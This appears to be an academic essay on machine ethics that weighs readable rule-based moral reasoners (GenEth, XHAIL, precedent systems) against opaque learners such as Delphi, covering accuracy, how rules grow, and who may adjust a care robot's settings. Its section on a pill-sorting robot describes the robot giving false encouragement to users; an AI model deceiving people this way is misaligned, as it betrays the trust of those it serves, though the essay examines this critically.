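This argument shows only that readable rules are incomplete. Designers gain from giving up readability only if an opaque learner would respond correctly to what the readable rules leave out.

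The claim that the vocabulary must be fixed is the easiest to answer. Anderson and Anderson discuss a similar complaint by the computer scientist Ross Quinlan, that descriptions like theirs must specify everything with a fixed set of attributes, and reply that GenEth's set of features "expands and contracts as needed". For example, ethicists might judge that the robot should remind a resident who is alone but wait if she has visitors. The two cases would have identical scores but contradictory verdicts, so privacy could be added as a feature to distinguish them.

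But this growth happens when an ethicist revises the principle, not while the robot is with a resident. Even with a revised principle, the robot would still need a way to perceive visitors, and the decision tree would need new examples before it could score any action on privacy. Somebody should also check how older cases score on new duties. Case 1, in which the driver changes lanes to avoid an object, was created before the duty to prevent imminent harm was added, and it counts as 0 on that duty by default.

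An agent that follows precedents can take in new factors more easily, because anyone who decides a case can introduce one, as the father did when he allowed a late cartoon because there was no school the next day. Each decision stays easy to explain, but the rule as a whole becomes less transparent. After a few hundred evenings, the family's norms would be scattered over a few hundred decisions, and a babysitter could not read them all in one place.

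Jahn and colleagues call the choice between interpretability and adaptability "a false dichotomy". They accept that hand-written rules adapt poorly and that trained networks are opaque, but they think one system can combine the strengths of both. In their therapy example, a single correction adds a readable rule about reporting foreseeable harm. The example is a good reply to the claim that readable rules cannot change.

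Some opacity remains, though. In practice, a language model will probably have to recognise foreseeable harms in a patient's message. And when the priorities don't resolve a conflict, the model has to settle it, and the readable rules don't explain its choice. Jahn and colleagues have not yet evaluated the full architecture. They plan to measure how much the moral guidance reduces the agent's performance, and whether the system can incorporate advice from real human overseers.

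The premise that morality is open-ended is harder to dismiss. If particularists are right, no list of features is complete for ethics as a whole. A medication robot needs only a list that is good enough for its job, but even that list may vary. Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) cite studies in which ethical requirements differ subtly between areas of the same region.

Anderson and Anderson keep their list short partly by letting the components that calculate the scores account for time and probability. This keeps the principle readable but makes the scoring more complicated, so someone who reads only the principle sees less of the moral reasoning.

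The missing premise about opaque learners is doubtful as a general claim. Delphi handles some unwritten exceptions well but gets others badly wrong. A language model given a description of the resident's visitors might well suggest waiting, but nobody could be sure of this in advance or know which other details would change its answer.

When a readable rule leaves something out, people can at least see the gap. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary program that American judges use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS does not consider the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to factor that in themselves, but many may not know they need to. With a transparent model, they could have seen the omission. Similarly, a nurse who reads the eldercare robot's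 seven duties can notice that privacy is missing and switch off spoken reminders during visiting hours. This requires a person who can fill the gap in time, which is realistic in a care home but not in a car that is about to hit someone.

### Whether readable models are less accurate

Rudin calls it a myth that complex models necessarily predict better than simple ones, which would be another source of the trade-off. Rudin argues that simple models often do about as well when the data are structured and the features are meaningful.

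COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a learning program called CORELS produced an equally accurate model with three rules. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from.

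The accuracy results apply only partly to ethics, because they compare programs that all start from the same table of meaningful features. GenEth also starts from such a table, but an ethicist has to make it, and much of the moral judgment goes into filling it in, for example in deciding that a reminder harms nobody. A robot in a resident's room starts from sounds and images, and Delphi starts from sentences. Rudin thinks that some interpretability is possible even in computer vision without a loss of accuracy, but agrees that interpretability is much harder to define there.

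Accuracy also means something different for a moral learner, which can only be tested against people's verdicts, whereas a prediction that someone will be arrested within two years can be checked against police records. High average accuracy can also hide rare but disastrous errors. A driving principle could agree with ethicists in 99% of cases and still permit the car to steer towards a child. The three-rule model treats an 18-year-old man differently from a woman of the same age with the same record. Because the rules are readable, people can see this, and many would object to it however well the model predicts.

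Rudin's experience with the grid is more relevant than the accuracy figures because readers can improve a moral rule in the same way, as with the tie over the child in the driving principle. But the engineers in New York learned of their mistakes when equipment failed, whereas nobody reports it when a resident is quietly embarrassed in front of her friends. The people improving a moral rule therefore have to look for its failures.

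The best evidence would come from training a readable learner and an opaque one on the same judged dilemmas and testing both on the same new ones. None of the researchers discussed so far has reported such a test. Anderson and Anderson argue that GenEth is better suited to ethics than a support vector machine or a decision tree, but give no figures. Alcaraz and colleagues compare their method with GenEth only by argument.

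Two experiments come close to testing this trade-off. The opaque agent did better than the agent with explicit rules on Dargasz's simulated bridge, but this was a single, fairly predictable world. Jiang and colleagues added written rules to Delphi, which improved its answers to extreme questions and slightly worsened its answers to ordinary ones, though the hybrid still relied on Delphi for many of its judgments. Guarini's cases of killing and letting die would suit a proper test because an interpretable learner could use their few named motives and consequences as features.

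### How large a readable rule can get

If a rule grows whenever somebody corrects it, it may eventually become too long to read. The Andersons' three principles give some idea of how fast this happens. The last column leaves out thresholds set to the lowest possible value, since they restrict nothing:

| Principle | Duties | Clauses | Thresholds | Thresholds that restrict something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
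| Refused treatment (MedEthEx) | 3 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Assisted driving | 5 | 5 | 25 | 9 |
| Eldercare robot | 7 | 10 | 70 | 56 |

If the number of clauses grows in proportion to the number of duties, the number of thresholds grows with the square of the number of duties. Doubling the eldercare robot's duties to 14 would then require 20 clauses and 280 thresholds. If the clauses instead double with every two extra duties, as they do between the driving and eldercare principles, 13 duties would require 80 clauses and 1,040 thresholds. These estimates are rough because they are based on only three principles from three domains.

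GenEth adds a clause only to cover a case that the existing clauses miss, so a principle never has more clauses than training cases. The driving principle grew from one clause to five over its six cases. But because people correct a principle by adding cases, one that they correct often will tend to grow.

When a principle becomes unreadable depends on what the reader wants to do with it. Rudin cites the psychological finding that people can handle about seven things at once, give or take two. Five of the eldercare principle's ten clauses restrict all seven duties, so checking a decision against just one of them is already about as much as a person can do comfortably. Nobody can keep all 56 thresholds in mind at once. Liao and colleagues assumed that the principle always puts actions in a consistent order, but two of its clauses can rank three actions in a circle. If people who work closely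 with the principle can miss that, it is probably no longer readable as a whole, even though each decision is still easy to follow.

A computer can still check the principle when it has become too complex for people to follow. Each differential has at most nine values, from −4 to 4, so there are fewer than five million possible lists of seven differentials. A program can check them all and report every tie. Nobody could do the same for all the sentences that Delphi might receive.

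The length of a rule also depends on its format. "Prefer the action with the higher total score" is a single sentence, but in GenEth's format it needs a separate clause for every way of just tipping the balance. With two duties, *a* and *b*, and differentials from −2 to 2, there are four:

- Δa ≥ −1 and Δb ≥ 2
- Δa ≥ 0 and Δb ≥ 1
- Δa ≥ 1 and Δb ≥ 0
- Δa ≥ 2 and Δb ≥ −1

Writing the rule as clauses takes 18 clauses for three duties, 365 for five, and 7,875 for seven, while weights would express it in one line. Someone who saw only the clauses might mistake a simple moral rule for a hopelessly complicated one.

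Long sets of rules aren't always a problem. Ramanayake and Nallur cite an estimate that adapting a self-driving car to a particular place would take nearly 200 rules. Nobody could remember them all, but lawyers work with much longer codes by looking up the few provisions that apply. This is harder when the rules interact, because a reader then has to find every exception and priority that might change the result.

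More duties also mean more scores that could be wrong. Rudin notes that if people mistype 1% of COMPAS's factors, more than half of the completed questionnaires will contain an error. The eldercare robot needs 42 scores for each decision because it rates each of its six actions on seven duties. If each score had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about a third of its decisions would involve at least one wrong score.

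### The methods side by side

*Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Arkin and colleagues) describes a robot that helps older adults practise sorting their pills. It has to decide whether to tell them honestly how they are doing or to encourage them falsely so that they don't give up. It acts on the stored case most similar to the current situation, rather than learning a general rule.

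| Method | What the system learns | Who supplies the features | What a justification cites | How people correct a mistake | What happens with an unforeseen feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEth | Clauses with thresholds | An ethicist, case by case | A clause and the scores | Enter a new case and learn again | No effect until an ethicist names it |
| XHAIL | Rules with exceptions | The designers | A rule and the facts | Add a judged case and learn again | No effect until a designer adds a term for it |
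| Precedents | Priorities among reasons | Whoever decides the cases | An earlier decision | Distinguish or delete the precedent | Once somebody names it, the case may be open |
| Advisor's corrections | Rules and priorities | The advisor and the designers | A rule and its priority | Name the right action and the reason | No effect until an advisor objects |
| Weighted reasons | Weights | Experts | Reasons and their weights | Change a weight or the structure | No effect until an expert adds it |
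| Value-based argumentation | Usually nothing, since the audience chooses the ranking | Whoever writes the arguments | Arguments and the ranking of values | Change the ranking or add an argument | No effect until somebody makes an argument from it |
| Pill-sorting robot | How often to take each action in each case | The designers | The most similar case | Add or change a case | No effect, so the robot still uses the nearest case |
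| Delphi | The weights of a network | Nobody, since the network picks them up from text | Nothing that a person can read | Train it again or add outside rules | It may respond, rightly or wrongly |

The last column contains the strongest evidence for a trade-off. In every readable method, a feature that nobody foresaw has no effect until a person names it. Only Delphi might respond to it without that step. In most other respects, readable rules can be quite flexible.

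A designer could combine the two by using a language model to flag considerations that the rule's vocabulary lacks. In the resident's room, the model might alert a nurse that three other people can hear the reminder, and the nurse could judge whether that matters. The rule would still determine what the robot does, and the staff could read any change to it. If the model failed to flag the visitors, the robot would act as it does now.

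### Adjustable character and who may adjust it

People can also make an agent more flexible by changing its settings. Ramanayake and Nallur built a simulated medication-reminding robot whose design draws on virtue ethics, the tradition that starts from good character instead of rules. Its settings determine how it treats autonomy, wellbeing and risk, and it uses an editable collection of cases with experts' opinions. They tried four character profiles in six cases and asked two ethicists to rate the results. Some of the behaviour they wanted was impossible under any setting.

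That limit is to be expected, because settings change how the robot weighs the considerations it already has. No value of the autonomy setting will stop it from mentioning an antidepressant in front of visitors. Editing the cases allows finer changes, but it would help here only if case descriptions could include who else is in the room.

The labels on such settings are easy to read but not very informative. A manager who raises "autonomy" from 5 to 7 can't tell from the number which refusals the robot will now accept. A program could work this out if the rule is explicit and the list of perceptions is short. For the Andersons' eldercare robot, it could check every combination of the ten perceptions and show the manager those in which a change to the rule would alter the robot's action.

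Chen and colleagues let people choose a whole moral framework in advance: utilitarianism, Kantian ethics, social justice theory, the ethics of care, virtue ethics, or "folk morality". The cases for folk morality come from a survey of 100 members of the public, and those for the other frameworks come from 22 ethics experts. The robot's decisions depend only on whether the person is doing acceptably or poorly and whether they are calm or frustrated.

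The robot chooses among actions at random, with probabilities taken from the survey. If false encouragement has a probability of 60%, two people in the same situation may be treated differently, and only chance explains the difference. The probabilities reflect disagreement among the respondents, but it is hard to see how that disagreement could justify lying to one person and not to the other.

False encouragement also conflicts with transparency more directly. A woman who knows that her robot praises her whenever she gets frustrated will stop believing the praise. The designers could tell everyone except her about the rule, but she has the best claim to know it. This conflict would remain however short the rule was.

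Somebody also has to decide who may change an agent's rule. Ramanayake and Nallur imagine that the care facility would adjust the robot. The facility knows its residents, but it has its own interests. If it is short of nurses, it could raise the autonomy setting so the robot accepts more refusals and calls for help less often, and describe this as respect for the residents.

Jahn and colleagues give the moral advisor the final say. The advisor could be a user, an overseer, a committee of experts, a set of norms from a public process, or a mixture of these. The choice matters in their own example because, if the patient who plans to hurt himself is also the advisor, he can rank his wish for no intervention above the rule about reporting harm.

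A reasonable division would let each competent resident change how the robot treats her own refusals and privacy, within limits she can't remove by herself. Changes that affect everyone would need approval from people who don't gain from them. Limits can also block justified exceptions, as Olson and Forbus's unchangeable axioms do, so somebody needs the authority to revise them slowly and in public. The robot should also record who changed what and when, so that a resident could check, for example, whether it began to respect her autonomy more in the same week that the night shift lost a nurse.
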